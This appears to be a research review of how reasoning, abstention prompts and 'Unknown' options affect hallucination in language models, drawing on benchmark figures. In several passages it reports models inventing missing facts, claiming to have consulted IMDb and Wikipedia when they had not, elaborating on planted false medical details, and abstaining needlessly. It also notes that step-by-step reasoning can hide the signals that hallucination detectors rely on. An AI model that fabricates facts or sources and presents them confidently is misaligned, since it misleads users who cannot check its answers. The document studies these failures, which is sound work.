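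Thinking may not have caused every lost answer. If a model chooses its words with some randomness, two runs in the same mode will also differ on some questions. This noise would inflate both of the last two columns but should roughly cancel out in the overall gain, so the evidence for a modest net benefit is stronger than the evidence for the exact number of losses.

The paper defines the value of thinking on a question x as

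Δ(x) = μ_T(x) − μ_N(x)

where μ_T is the model's average score on that question with thinking and μ_N its average score without. Δ can be positive on average and still be negative for many individual questions, and a user who doesn't know the right answer can't tell which ones. The researchers used the idea in training instead. Their method has the model attempt each question both ways and compares every attempt with the average of the mixed group, so reasoning that does worse than a direct answer earns a lower reward. This improved factual accuracy on several tests without harming mathematics, but it requires retraining, so it isn't available to someone who can only change the prompt.

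OpenAI's system card for o3 and o4-mini (2025), its report on testing those models, includes results on PersonQA, a set of questions about public figures. The older o1 got 47% right and had a hallucination rate of 16%. Both numbers were higher for o3, at 59% and 33%, which OpenAI attributed to o3 making more claims overall. The smaller o4-mini did worse than both on each measure, with 36% right and a hallucination rate of 48%. All three models reason before they answer, so these figures don't show that reasoning causes hallucination, as the press took them to suggest. They do show that right answers and invented ones can increase together.

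### When the facts are in front of the model

Another way to separate reasoning from memory is to give the model all the relevant facts. *HalluWorld* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2026) does this with simulated worlds and counts any claim that is false in the simulation as a hallucination. This definition is broader than inventing a fact, since it includes miscounting objects. One part of the benchmark describes rooms on a grid, with objects, doors, fires and floods, and includes 839 questions about them. Another uses chess positions, and a third uses long logs of terminal commands. Software determines the right answers to the grid and chess questions, and all answers are marked using fixed rules.

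The table gives hallucination rates for two of Anthropic's models from early 2026, first without thinking and then with it. The chess figures are for positions shown as a plain board.

| Questions | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Grid: what is visible now | 3.7% → 1.7% | 2.8% → 1.1% |
| Grid: what happened earlier | 3.8% → 3.8% | 5.0% → 6.2% |
| Grid: cause and effect | 20.1% → 25.2% | 19.7% → 24.0% |
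| Grid: what cannot be known | 3.4% → 3.4% | 1.1% → 1.1% |
| Grid: all questions | 5.9% → 6.4% | 7.2% → 7.7% |
| Chess: all questions | 33.3% → 24.7% | 39.7% → 19.8% |

Thinking halved the already low error rate on questions about what the model could see, presumably because it gave the model a chance to reread the description carefully. But it raised the error rate on questions about cause and effect, such as which squares a person could still cross after a flood had spread for several turns. The researchers suggest that looking ahead gives a model more opportunities to make up plausible intermediate states. Written text can also mislead a model even when it is accurate. In one level, Opus 4.6 was wrong 42.0% of the time when the room contained a notice correctly explaining the rules, and 28.4% of the time without it.

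Thinking doesn't always make models worse at predicting consequences. In the chess test, which also asks what would happen after hypothetical moves, thinking reduced errors on those questions from 49% to 44% for Sonnet 4.6 and from 52% to 13% for GPT-5.4-mini. On the hardest grid questions, which mix several types, Sonnet 4.6 got 17.9% wrong with thinking and 20.0% wrong without it. The losses on cause and effect may therefore be specific to these grid worlds, some of which contain notices that contradict what the model can see.

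The gains on other tests were sometimes very large. GPT-5.5 was wrong on 48.3% of the chess questions without thinking and 0.3% with it. On the terminal logs, its accuracy rose from 86.4% to 94.9%, and Sonnet 4.6 improved from 79.2% to 86.2% at its highest setting. Most of these tests limited answers to 256 tokens, which left little room for a model to reason without being asked, so the direct answers probably contained less reasoning than those in many other studies.

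### Does reasoning make models more willing to abstain?

In *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) found that, among the models they compared, reasoning models were less likely than the others to abstain when they should. This is surprising because a model that works through a question could notice that it lacks a fact and admit it.

Their benchmark draws on 20 datasets and contains more than 35,000 questions that have no definite answer, along with ordinary questions for comparison. Some of the unanswerable questions ask about things nobody knows, rest on a false premise or depend on personal opinion. Others omit essential information. For example, one asks how much medicine to give a dog when the prescription is per kilogram, but doesn't mention the dog's weight. The researchers tested 20 models and counted a response as abstention if it admitted ignorance, expressed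 uncertainty or pointed out what was missing. Their main measure, recall, is the share of unanswerable questions on which the model abstained. Another language model marked the responses and agreed with human judgments on 88% of a sample.

To isolate the effect of reasoning, one study compared two reasoning models, DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B and s1.1 32B, with the ordinary models they were built from, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 32B respectively. Abstention was 24% lower on average in the reasoning models. It fell even in mathematics and science, where such models usually improve most.

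The mathematics questions show how this happens. The researchers took problems from GSM8K and similar tests and deleted everything except the final question. For the baker's problem, that would leave only "How many bags does the baker fill?" A good response would ask how many rolls there were. Reasoning models often made up the missing details in their written steps, worked through the arithmetic and gave a definite answer.

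Because reasoning models have had extra training, the 24% drop could come from that training rather than the step-by-step reasoning. Two further experiments help separate these explanations. In one, the researchers let s1.1 reason for between 512 and 4,096 tokens before forcing it to answer. More reasoning improved its accuracy on answerable questions, but its abstention stayed level on the GSM8K problems and fell on another set of unanswerable word problems. DeepSeek's model showed the same trend, while results for OpenAI's o1 were mixed. So longer reasoning can reduce abstention even when the model stays the same.

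The other experiment compared copies of Tülu 3, an open model, released after each stage of its training. Abstention improved on most kinds of question as the model learned from example answers and human preferences, then got worse in the last stage, which rewarded answers that a program could verify as correct. This is more direct evidence than Kalai and colleagues had that rewarding correct answers teaches models to guess, though it comes from one family of models.

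Reasoning models may detect a problem with a question but answer it anyway. Kirichenko and colleagues found more expressions of doubt in the reasoning than in the final answers, which were often definite. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly reports that reasoning models' internal states differ between solvable and unsolvable problems, yet the models fail to abstain. Doubts in the reasoning aren't a very reliable warning. When Kirichenko and colleagues counted them as abstentions, they also got more false alarms, especially from s1.1, whose makers had encouraged it to write "Wait" and question itself.

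A prompt can partly make up for this. The researchers wrote a system prompt, a standing instruction that precedes the user's question, to describe when the model should not give a definite answer. This made both ordinary and reasoning models abstain more often, without making them abstain much more on questions they should have answered. The researchers doubt that the prompt addresses the underlying problem, but for a user it matters more that reasoning models still respond to it.

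More recent evidence is less one-sided. In *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents*, Qiu, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked models to judge whether texts contained hallucinations and let them answer "uncertain". One part of the test contained only encyclopedia-style descriptions of things that don't exist. Averaged over five Qwen3 models, thinking made "uncertain" verdicts less common. The researchers interpret this as a sign that the models became more confident and more willing to give a definite judgment.

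But the models' scores on these texts also rose. A model gets one point for identifying a text as false and half a point for answering "uncertain", so the average score would have stayed the same if thinking had turned equal numbers of "uncertain" verdicts into right and wrong ones. More of them must have become right than wrong. However, every text in this part was false, so a model that became more likely to call any text false would also have scored higher. The result therefore doesn't show whether the extra confidence was justified. Judging a text also differs from answering a question, where the model has to supply the facts itself.

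In HalluWorld, thinking made almost no difference to whether the Claude models recognised unanswerable questions about the grid. The terminal logs were harder. Even GPT-5.5 with thinking gave a definite answer to 23% of the questions that the log didn't contain enough information to answer. GPT-5.5 did best on these questions with high reasoning, but did worse with low, medium or very high reasoning than with none. Sonnet 4.6 improved steadily as it reasoned for longer.

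Reasoning therefore doesn't have a fixed effect on abstention, and a developer's training choices probably matter more. For example, OpenAI's o4-mini and GPT-5-mini are both reasoning models, but GPT-5-mini abstained far more often on SimpleQA. The 24% drop comes from two models from early 2025 and shouldn't be applied to a current model without testing.

### Errors that are harder to detect

Detection programs could help catch invented facts that remain after step-by-step reasoning. These programs usually look for signs of doubt, such as a low probability assigned by the model to its own words, low stated confidence, or different answers when the question is repeated. Cheng, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Obscures Hallucination Cues in Large Language Models*, found that step-by-step prompts reduce errors but often make these signs less useful.

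One study tested four open-weight models with three versions of the prompt, mostly on factual questions. Accuracy usually rose, but the size of the gain depended heavily on how answers were marked. When answers had to match the wording of the reference answer, a plain step-by-step prompt raised Llama 3.1 8B's score from 30.3% to 35.1% on PopQA, a closed-book test that includes many obscure subjects, and from 79.4% to 81.6% on TriviaQA. When answers were marked by meaning instead, the gain on PopQA grew to 17 points and the gain on TriviaQA disappeared.

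The researchers scored the detectors by AUROC, the probability that a detector rates a randomly chosen wrong answer as more likely to be wrong than a randomly chosen right one. An AUROC of 50% is no better than guessing. In a preliminary test on multiple-choice science questions, a small reasoning model made by DeepSeek improved from 67.4% to 87.9% accuracy when it wrote out steps. But the AUROC of a detector based on the probability of the model's answer fell from 78% to 70%.

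One of the paper's examples shows why. A model answers that the Earth is closest to the Sun "during the summer", when the closest point is actually in early January. Without steps, the detector gives the answer a high hallucination score. With steps, the model first writes an explanation of the Earth's orbit and then reaches the same wrong conclusion, but the score is no longer high. Once the explanation points to summer, "summer" is a very probable next word, because its probability now reflects how well it fits the explanation, which may be wrong.

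A model's stated confidence can mislead in the same way. One model gave a wrong answer when researchers asked for Walter Matthau's first film. With a step-by-step prompt, its answer cited "reliable sources such as IMDb and Wikipedia", although it had consulted neither, and its stated confidence rose from 0.2 to 1.0. Asking the question repeatedly was more informative because the answers disagreed, which is a warning sign. The right answer, *The Kentuckian*, appeared in 3 of 15 attempts in one check and 1 of 20 in another.

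Step-by-step prompts lowered the AUROC in 440 of 768 settings (57%) across eight detectors and all combinations of model, prompt, dataset and marking method. Even if the prompts had no effect, about half the settings would get slightly worse by chance. A detector that asks the model to compare its answer with other attempts got worse in 68 of 96 settings, while one that measures how much repeated answers differ got worse in 48 of 96.

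AUROC may also fall because reasoning steps correct mistakes that the model was already unsure about, which are the easiest to detect. The remaining mistakes would then be the ones that were hard to detect all along, so a lower AUROC doesn't prove that reasoning hides the signs of a particular error. Reasoning does hide them in the Earth and Matthau examples, where the answer stays wrong and the warning disappears, but the overall AUROC mixes the two effects.

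Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, found a small effect in the opposite direction. They trained detectors on the activity of individual neurons, the small computing units inside a model, using five models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The average AUROC was 78.3% for direct answers and 80.6% for step-by-step prompts. The results varied a lot. With step-by-step prompts, AUROC on general knowledge questions rose from 82.4% to 99.5% for Mistral 7B but fell from 80.5% to 69.8% for Llama 3.1 8B.

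Vaddi and Vaddi trained a separate detector for each kind of prompt, and the useful neurons often differed between prompts. Cheng and colleagues applied detectors that needed no training to both direct and reasoned answers. The two results are compatible if reasoning changes where the signs of an error appear without removing them. A detector that worked on direct answers may not work on reasoned ones, so anyone who adds a step-by-step prompt should retest their detector.

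### Can reasoning supply a missing fact?

Written steps often help even with questions that need a single fact, which suggests they do more than repair bad combinations of facts. Llama 3.1 8B improved on PopQA, where most questions are about one property of one thing, and GPT-5's accuracy on SimpleQA roughly doubled when it reasoned normally instead of minimally. Since reasoning adds no facts, these models must have stored at least some of the answers without being able to produce them immediately.

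For example, on the Matthau question, a model that names *The Kentuckian* in 3 of 15 attempts probably has some record of the right answer but usually gives another. Writing down related facts, such as the actor's other early films, could make the right title more probable, just as writing "Utzon" makes "Copenhagen" more probable. But it could also make a wrong title more probable, which would explain why thinking both corrects wrong answers and overturns right ones on TriviaQA.

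Better guessing could also account for some of the gains. Quiz questions often contain several clues, and a model that considers them one at a time can rule out candidates without remembering the answer. A correct guess raises the accuracy score as much as a recalled answer does. The difference matters for reducing invented facts because the model may present even a well-reasoned guess as something it knows.

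The original explanation fits better when the model never stored the fact. In the mathematics problems used by Kirichenko and colleagues, the reasoning models had no way to find the missing information and often invented it. Asked about the village library in Jutland, a model that reasons step by step might likewise invent an architect as well as the birthplace, and connect the two with a plausible argument. The user would then have more claims to check, which helps if they look up the architect. If they don't, the wrong answer will probably seem more convincing than it would without the reasoning.

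## What happens when a prompt permits "I don't know"?

Telling a model that it may say "I don't know" adds only a sentence to the prompt, and of the three techniques it targets invented facts most directly. Anthropic's developer documentation, as of October 2025, listed it first among strategies against hallucination and claimed that it "can drastically reduce false information". Experiments mostly show that it makes wrong answers rarer, but the number of right answers lost as well varies enormously between models.

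### One piece of advice for three situations

In one of Anthropic's sample prompts, Claude analyses a report on a company takeover and should reply "I don't have enough information to confidently assess this" if it is unsure or the report lacks the information. In another, about a privacy policy, Claude should write "No relevant quotes found" when no passage supports its analysis. Anthropic gives no figures to support the advice, and warns that its techniques reduce hallucinations but don't eliminate them.

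Both samples include a document, but people also follow the same advice when they ask questions without one. The model then has to judge something quite different, as the village library in Jutland can illustrate.

| Situation | Example | Typical wording | What the model has to recognise |
|---|---|---|---|
| The document lacks the fact | The user pastes in a leaflet about the library that doesn't name its architect | "If the text doesn't contain the answer, say so." | The leaflet has no such passage |
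| The question has no definite answer | "Who will run the library in 2060?" | "If nobody can know the answer, explain why." | Something is wrong with the question |
| The answer exists, but the model may not know it | "Who designed the library?", with no document | "If you truly don't know, say 'I don't know'." | Its own memory of the name is unreliable |

If the prompt includes a leaflet, the model can search it for the architect's name and fail to find it. In the closed-book case, it has no text to search, so the result depends on whether some internal signal separates a remembered name from an invented one. Permission to say "I don't know" should therefore work better when the model has a document than when it answers from memory.

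### How a model comes to abstain

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) investigates what determines whether Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model, answers a question or declines. Researchers looked for features, which are patterns of internal activity that correspond to a concept. One group of features, active by default, pushes the model to reply that it has too little information. A question about the basketball player Michael Jordan also activates features for familiar people and things, which suppress the default, so the model answers. The name Michael Batkin is unfamiliar, so the default stays on and the model declines. When the researchers artificially switched on the "known answer" features, the model quite consistently replied that Batkin plays chess.

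The same thing can happen without any interference when the model recognises a name but knows nothing else about the person. The name may still suppress the default, and the model then makes up something plausible. The signal therefore depends partly on familiarity rather than knowledge. On this account, a question about a forgotten early building by Utzon could be riskier than one about an architect nobody has heard of.

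The mechanism isn't unique to Claude. According to *Entity recognition feature steering in Gemma 2 2B*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Ferrando and colleagues found corresponding features in a small Google model. The post also describes an error that permission to say "I don't know" is unlikely to prevent. In Arabic, the model confidently places the Eiffel Tower in Dubai, and the familiarity mechanism works the same way on this false claim as on true ones.

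Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, measured the decision itself, in ten open-weight models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They mixed answerable questions with unanswerable ones, such as questions about a passage that lacks the answer and multi-hop questions with a supporting document removed. Before a model writes its first token, it gives every possible token a score. The researchers took the highest score among tokens that begin a reply like "I don't know", and subtracted it from the highest score among all other tokens:

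Δ(x) = z_answer(x) − z_abstain(x)

The model leans towards answering a question when Δ is positive and towards abstaining when it is negative. The sign of Δ matched what the model did 97.6% of the time. Δ tended to be lower for unanswerable questions, so all ten models had some internal signal that something was missing. But Δ was still positive for 27% of the unanswerable questions, ranging from 11% in one Qwen model to 41% in one Gemma model.

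Δ is roughly the sum of contributions from the model's components, so the researchers could trace each contribution to its layer. About 5% of the components accounted for the decision in a typical model. Components that favour answering tend to be in earlier layers, and those that favour abstaining in later ones. Even on unanswerable questions where the model abstained, Δ moved towards answering through the first 80% of the layers before moving back towards abstaining. The model answers when this late shift is too weak.

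The researchers then made the abstaining components up to three times as strong. Answers to unanswerable questions fell from 29.6% to 19.7%, but needless abstentions on answerable questions rose from 32.0% to 41.5%. Even making these components a thousand times as strong didn't stop the models from answering unanswerable questions. Boosting the answering components tenfold, by contrast, almost eliminated needless abstentions. The components' names are somewhat rough, since removing the "answering" components turned far more abstentions into answers than answers into abstentions, apparently because the models became worse at telling the two kinds of question apart.

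The models also contained more information than they used. A small separate network that read only these components made the right decision about 81% of the time, compared with 69% for the sign of Δ. It also cut needless abstentions from 32.0% to 12.7%. That method requires access to the model's internals, which someone typing a prompt doesn't have.

Both accounts may be right, though they seem to conflict because abstaining is the default in Anthropic's and answering comes first in the other. Anthropic's main example is an unfamiliar name, but an unanswerable question can be full of familiar names, which would suppress the default from the start. Nguyen and colleagues didn't study wrong answers to answerable questions, so their result covers only the first two situations in the table.

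Neither project tested a permission instruction, so we can only infer its effect on this contest. A simple guess is that it subtracts some amount b from Δ on every question. The model would then abstain wherever Δ had been below b. Answers with a narrow lead would turn into "I don't know" whether they were right or wrong, while the model would still give a confidently wrong "Aalborg". The instruction would move the cut-off, by a different distance in each model, without making Δ better at separating good answers from bad ones.

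### When a document should settle the question

Hintsanen (2026), in *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification*, tested a system prompt that told models to abstain when the evidence was insufficient. The test had only 50 items and used three old OpenAI models. In ten items, the supplied text contained the answer. The other 40 called for abstention because the text was missing, the text was on topic but lacked the answer, two sources contradicted each other, or the user demanded a confident answer that the text couldn't support.

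With the instruction, the number of items on which the model answered when it should have abstained, or otherwise hallucinated, fell from 25 to 3 for GPT-3.5-turbo, from 19 to 0 for GPT-4o-mini and from 15 to 0 for GPT-4o. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o each declined one of the ten items they could have answered. Hintsanen reports this as 10% over-cautious abstention, but with only ten items, the true rate could be anywhere from under 1% to over 40%.

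Part of the improvement comes from how the test defines a hallucination. When two sources disagreed, GPT-4o-mini with the plain prompt always picked one, which accounts for 10 of its 19 errors. The plain prompt didn't tell it to abstain in such cases. A user might well prefer an answer that mentions the conflict, and many would accept one that follows the better source. On these items, the instruction mainly gave the model the rule that the test applied.

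Another part of the study used 100 questions from TruthfulQA, a set built around common misconceptions, and left the space for supplied text empty. Without the instruction, the models answered every question. With it, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini abstained on all 100 and GPT-3.5-turbo on 62. Hintsanen counted every answer as a hallucination, even a true one, because no evidence had been supplied, so the result measures how well the models followed the instruction. The two better models must have known some of the answers, which suggests that a system prompt written for work with documents could stop a model from using its general knowledge if someone reused it for ordinary questions.

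### When the question contains an invention

A model may also need to object to something the user presents as fact. Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-model assurance analysis showing large language models are highly vulnerable*, wrote 300 fictional patient cases and planted one invented detail in each: a laboratory test, a physical or radiological sign, or a medical condition. They gave the cases to six models and counted a hallucination whenever a model elaborated on the invented detail.

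With default settings this happened in 66% of cases on average. A cautionary prompt lowered the figure to 44%. GPT-4o did best, with its rate falling from 53% to 23%. Setting the models' temperature to zero, which makes a model always choose its most probable next token, made no significant difference. This is unsurprising if the invented explanation was already the most probable text.

The cautionary prompt did more than permit "I don't know". Mount Sinai, the researchers' institution, describes it in *AI Chatbots Can Run With Medical Misinformation, Study Finds* as a one-line reminder that the information provided might be inaccurate. HealthDay's *AI Chatbots Easily Misled by Fake Medical Info* quotes the researchers' own summary, which says the prompt also restricted models to clinically validated facts and asked them to "acknowledge uncertainty instead of speculating further". Every case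 contained an error, so warning models about inaccurate information nearly told them what to look for. The hallucination rate also doesn't measure whether the warning made models doubt genuine symptoms and tests, which could matter just as much in a hospital.

GPT-5 did worse than GPT-4o when the prompt contained no caution, but much better when it had one. *New Model, Old Risks?* (Omar, Agbareia and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-5 adopted or elaborated on the invented detail in 65% of runs, and that a single mitigation prompt reduced this to 7.67%. That is a very large effect for so little text, but the model still built on the invented detail in about one run in 13.

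AbstentionBench, unlike these clinical tests, also contained ordinary questions, and its system prompt caused only a little over-abstention on them.

### When the model has only its memory

In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) tested plain permission on questions that all have a known answer. Permission was one of the baselines for their main interest, a longer prompt with stated rewards, confidence scores and principles of honesty. They used the 14,267 questions of PopQA, many about obscure subjects, and SimpleQA Verified, which is much harder.

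In the plain prompt, the researchers told the model to answer the question and to begin with "Answer:". In the permission prompt, they added "If you truly don't know, first say 'I don't know'" and told the model to follow any "I don't know" with its best guess. They counted such a reply as an abstention and used the guess to find out what the model would otherwise have answered.

The table converts their results to 1,000 questions. Each cell gives the number without permission and then with it.

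| Test and model | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" or no answer | False-answer rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA, GPT-5-mini | 453 → 226 | 517 → 64 | 30 → 710 | 53.3% → 22.0% |
| PopQA, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 555 → 475 | 444 → 229 | 1 → 296 | 44.4% → 32.5% |
| PopQA, Llama 3 8B | 305 → 2 | 658 → 0 | 37 → 998 | 68.3% → 12.1% |
| SimpleQA Verified, GPT-5-mini | 127 → 28 | 873 → 129 | 0 → 843 | 87.3% → 82.2% |
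| SimpleQA Verified, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 274 → 201 | 726 → 417 | 0 → 382 | 72.6% → 67.5% |
| SimpleQA Verified, Llama 3 8B | 55 → 0 | 941 → 0 | 4 → 1,000 | 94.5% → no answers |

On PopQA, permission to say "I don't know" cut GPT-5-mini's coverage from 97% to 29%. It made about an eighth as many false statements and gave half as many right answers, avoiding two wrong answers for every right one it lost. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small Google model, reacted much less strongly. It avoided nearly three wrong answers for each right one it lost, but about a third of the answers it still gave were wrong. Llama 3 8B practically stopped answering, giving an outright answer to about 30 of the 14,267 questions, so its low false-answer rate means very little.

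If a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses one, permission to say "I don't know" helped all three models. The net score per 1,000 questions rose from −64 to 162 for GPT-5-mini and from 111 to 246 for Gemini. Llama's rose from −353 to about 2, mostly because it declined to answer.

The best guesses show how well the models chose when to abstain. The published figures imply that 78% of the answers GPT-5-mini gave outright on PopQA were right, compared with 36% of its guesses after "I don't know". If it had abstained at random, both numbers would have been about 48%. For Gemini, the corresponding figures were 68% and 31%. Both models therefore have a usable signal of when they are likely to be wrong, but it is weak, since GPT-5-mini guessed correctly on more than a third of the questions it had declined.

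Permission to say "I don't know" cut GPT-5-mini's wrong answers on SimpleQA Verified from 873 to 129, a fall of 85%. But the answers it still gave were hardly more trustworthy, since 82% of them were wrong, compared with 87% before, and a difference that small could be due to chance. GPT-5-mini came close to abstaining at random, which lowers the number of wrong answers "without improving a single decision", as Zhang, Wang and colleagues put it in *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026).

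### How far these figures carry over to ordinary use

The I-CALM experiment may have exaggerated the effect of permission because its prompt also asked for a best guess. A model could write "I don't know" and still give its answer, so a prompt without that request might produce fewer abstentions. People using the researchers' wording would also still see the guesses and might believe them.

With Zong and colleagues' plain prompt, GPT-5-mini never abstained on SimpleQA Verified. Kalai and colleagues had found that, without explicit permission to abstain, it gave no answer to more than half of the original SimpleQA questions. The two results are not directly comparable, because the question sets overlap only partly and Zong and colleagues ran the model with minimal reasoning. Their plain prompt also required a fixed reply format with no obvious place to express doubt. Some of the benefit of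 permission may therefore come from offsetting the effect of that format. If so, a user who simply types a question would gain less.

There is also some doubt about whether the GPT-5-mini results came from that model. The paper's appendix lists the address the researchers used for it as "openai/gpt-5.5", the name of a different and much stronger model. This could be a slip in the write-up. The results for Gemini and Llama aren't affected, and they show how differently models react to the same sentence.

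That difference is hard to control because the instruction sets no threshold. "If you truly don't know" could mean abstaining below 10% confidence or below 60%, and each model in effect has its own cut-off. The usual alternative is to let the model answer everything and have a separate program withhold the answers that look least reliable, with a cut-off the user can adjust. On PopQA, this made little difference to Gemini's false-answer rate. With permission to say "I don't know", 32.5% of its answers were wrong. When the researchers instead kept about the same number of answers, choosing those with the highest stated confidence, 33.0% were wrong.

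Zhang and colleagues made a similar comparison for models trained to abstain. They took TruthRL, a method that rewards right answers, penalises wrong ones and gives zero for abstaining, and compared it with an ordinary model plus an outside filter, set so that both answered the same share of questions. The best filter sampled several answers and measured how much they differed in meaning. About 85% of the answers it withheld were wrong, against 84% for the trained model's abstentions. The trained model still made fewer errors overall, because the training had also improved its answers. Even training therefore seems to make a model little better at identifying what it doesn't know than measuring the disagreement among its sampled answers. Training also fixes how often the model answers. TruthRL's answer rate barely changed when the researchers changed the reward for abstaining, and they cite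 other work in which it was hard to change trained models' answer rates through prompts.

### The models of late 2026

Evidence about the newest models is less direct. *Jais 3* (November 2026), a report on a family of Arabic-centred models, compares what models do when they can't answer questions from SimpleQA Verified correctly, in English and Arabic. With high-effort thinking, all six Jais 3 models mostly abstained. Most of the open-weight models in the comparison, and two of the three frontier models, guessed almost every time.

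These results describe how models behave on one test. They don't show how much permission to say "I don't know" would change that behavior. A model that nearly always guesses has the most to gain, but it could also have very little internal signal to use, in which case it might respond as Llama 3 8B did.

Current models still react strongly to a sentence about guessing. When Epoch AI asked for a single best guess, models almost stopped declining questions. That instruction is easy to follow because a model can always produce a name, whereas abstaining well requires choosing the right questions to decline. The effect of permission also depends on how often a model already declines. Claude Haiku 4.5 declined most of Epoch AI's questions without being invited to, so permission could prevent few further errors and could easily make it withhold some answers it would otherwise give.

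## When does an "I don't know" option do harm?

Some prompts list "Unknown" or "I don't know" among the possible answers instead of inviting the model to decline in its own words. Listing the option can lead a model to choose it on questions it would otherwise have answered correctly. In some experiments, models chose wrong answers more often when the option was listed, even though they rarely picked it.

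### True, false or unknown

*LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (Ling, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested three commercial models on 1,000 logic questions. Each question lists some facts and a claim that the facts either prove or refute. Half came from FLD, a set of artificial puzzles that need up to 20 steps, and half from FOLIO, which people wrote in ordinary language. The models first chose between "True" and "False" and then answered again with "Unknown" ("Uncertain" for FOLIO) as a third choice. Both prompts asked for step-by-step reasoning.

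The table shows results without and then with the third choice. Figures are shares of all questions, except in the last column. The wrong answers and false-answer rates are calculated from the published accuracy and abstention figures.

| Questions and model | Right | Wrong | "Unknown" | False-answer rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLD, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 78.4% → 53.0% | 21.6% → 4.6% | 42.4% | 21.6% → 8.0% |
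| FLD, GPT-5.4-nano | 61.9% → 23.2% | 38.1% → 7.4% | 69.4% | 38.1% → 24.2% |
| FLD, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 76.5% → 54.1% | 23.5% → 7.3% | 38.6% | 23.5% → 11.9% |
| FOLIO, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 87.0% → 75.4% | 13.0% → 5.2% | 19.4% | 13.0% → 6.5% |
| FOLIO, GPT-5.4-nano | 84.2% → 72.0% | 15.8% → 5.8% | 22.2% | 15.8% → 7.5% |
| FOLIO, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 88.0% → 79.2% | 12.0% → 5.4% | 15.4% | 12.0% → 6.4% |

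On average, accuracy fell by 19.8 points and the models chose "Unknown" for 34.5% of the questions. Ling and colleagues call this abstention inflation. But wrong answers also fell, from about 21% of all questions to 6%. For every 100 questions, the "Unknown" option removed about 20 right answers and 15 wrong ones. The ratio was better for GPT-5-mini on PopQA, where permission to abstain avoided two wrong answers for each right one lost. The "Unknown" option would still be worth offering if a wrong answer did at least 35% more harm than a right one did good.

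On a further set of questions, where the facts do leave the claim open, the models chose "Unknown" 85.1% of the time, so they weren't choosing it indiscriminately either. Without the option, they would have got all of these questions wrong.

Adding "Unknown" to four-option questions had almost no effect. Accuracy on 2,000 questions about science, medicine, logic and general knowledge fell by 1.2 points, and no model chose "Unknown" for more than 7.4% of the questions in any set. Relabelling the logic answers as A, B and C made little difference, so the layout alone doesn't explain the result.

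All these figures may differ for the public versions of the models. Ling and colleagues used copies hosted on a partner company's own servers, and they warn that these copies perform very differently from the public ones.

### A third answer called "Cerulean"

In one experiment, Ling and colleagues replaced "Unknown" with an unrelated word, "Triangular" or "Cerulean". The models chose the new word almost as often as "Unknown", and the rates differed by at most 6.2 points for any model and dataset. One model's output described its use of "Cerulean" as "a placeholder for uncertainty". The researchers conclude that an extra option triggers abstention, whatever the option means.

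Answering "Cerulean" could still be sensible caution, even though the word itself has nothing to do with being unsure about a proof. The instructions asked whether the claim was "true, false, or undetermined" before listing "True", "False" and "Cerulean" as the permitted answers, so a careful human reader would also work out that "Cerulean" stood for "undetermined". The experiment shows that the label hardly matters when the instructions make its meaning clear. To show that the meaning doesn't matter, the researchers would have had to ask only whether the claim was true or false, and still list "Cerulean" as a permitted answer.

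### Could the models have answered?

The researchers then went back to the questions on which the models had chosen "Unknown" and made them choose between "True" and "False". About 66% of these answers were right. Ling and colleagues take this as evidence that the models could have answered all along, but guessing would get 50% right. Suppose a model knows the answer to a share α of the questions and guesses the rest. Then

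0.66 = α + (1 − α)/2, so α = 0.32

On this estimate, the models could answer about a third of the questions they had given up on and were guessing on the others. The option seemed to do the most harm with GPT-5.4-nano on FLD, where it cut accuracy from 62% to 23%, but the model got only 52.5% right when forced to choose, which is no better than chance.

Whether abstaining was a mistake depends on how heavily wrong answers are penalized. If a right answer gains one point and a wrong one loses one, answering with a 66% chance of being right gains 0.32 points per question on average. If a wrong answer loses two points, answering loses 0.02 points on average. A stricter penalty would make abstaining clearly better, at least for a model that couldn't distinguish the questions it would get right from those it would get wrong.

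The rerun may also have made the questions easier. The follow-up message said that the question could "be reasoned out", which implied that "Unknown" was wrong. With "Unknown" ruled out, a model that can't find a proof of the claim can reasonably answer "False".

In one of the paper's examples, the facts imply that Jack is human and include the statement "Jack is either a human or a phone". The claim is that Jack is a thing and an iPhone, which is false if Jack can't be both human and a phone. In its reasoning, GPT-5.4-nano noted only that nothing forced Jack to be an iPhone, and the right conclusion from that was "Uncertain". Without the third option, the model answered "False". Ling and colleagues treat this as a case of the model abandoning a correct conclusion at the last moment, but its written reasoning had never ruled out that Jack was an iPhone.

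Their other example is better evidence. With only two options, the same model combined five facts to prove that "Kendra is presidential". With "Unknown" available, it found that no single fact stated one of the links it needed, and stopped without trying to derive that link. So an "Unknown" option may make a model stop looking for a proof too soon.

Abstention was also stable. When the researchers repeated the questions three times, the models chose "Unknown" again every time on 66% of them. Random slips would not produce this consistency, but lasting doubt about hard questions would. The models did abstain more on longer proofs, as expected if they were in real doubt, but the rate could exceed 20% even on proofs of one to three steps.

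When asked why they had abstained, the models nearly always gave the reason that the question was objectively unanswerable, and hardly ever that it was too difficult for them. Ling and colleagues interpreted this as the models denying an ability they had. But the prompt had defined the third answer as "undetermined given the facts", so the models were mostly repeating the wrong answer they had just given.

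### What the reasoning and the layers contain

Ling and colleagues also argue that the models often reach the right answer and then override it. They tested this with a small language model that classifies whether one text supports or contradicts another. Based on the written reasoning, it labelled each conclusion true, false or neither. Its label did not match the correct answer in 34.4% of cases without the "Unknown" option and 37.0% with it, a much smaller change than the 19.8-point fall in accuracy.

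This is weak evidence of an override. On the questions where the models abstained, the small model found the right answer in 40.6% of the reasoning texts and the opposite answer in 37.4%, a difference that could easily be due to chance, as the authors acknowledge. The small model's classifications also aren't very reliable, since it classified the reasoning about Jack as supporting "False".

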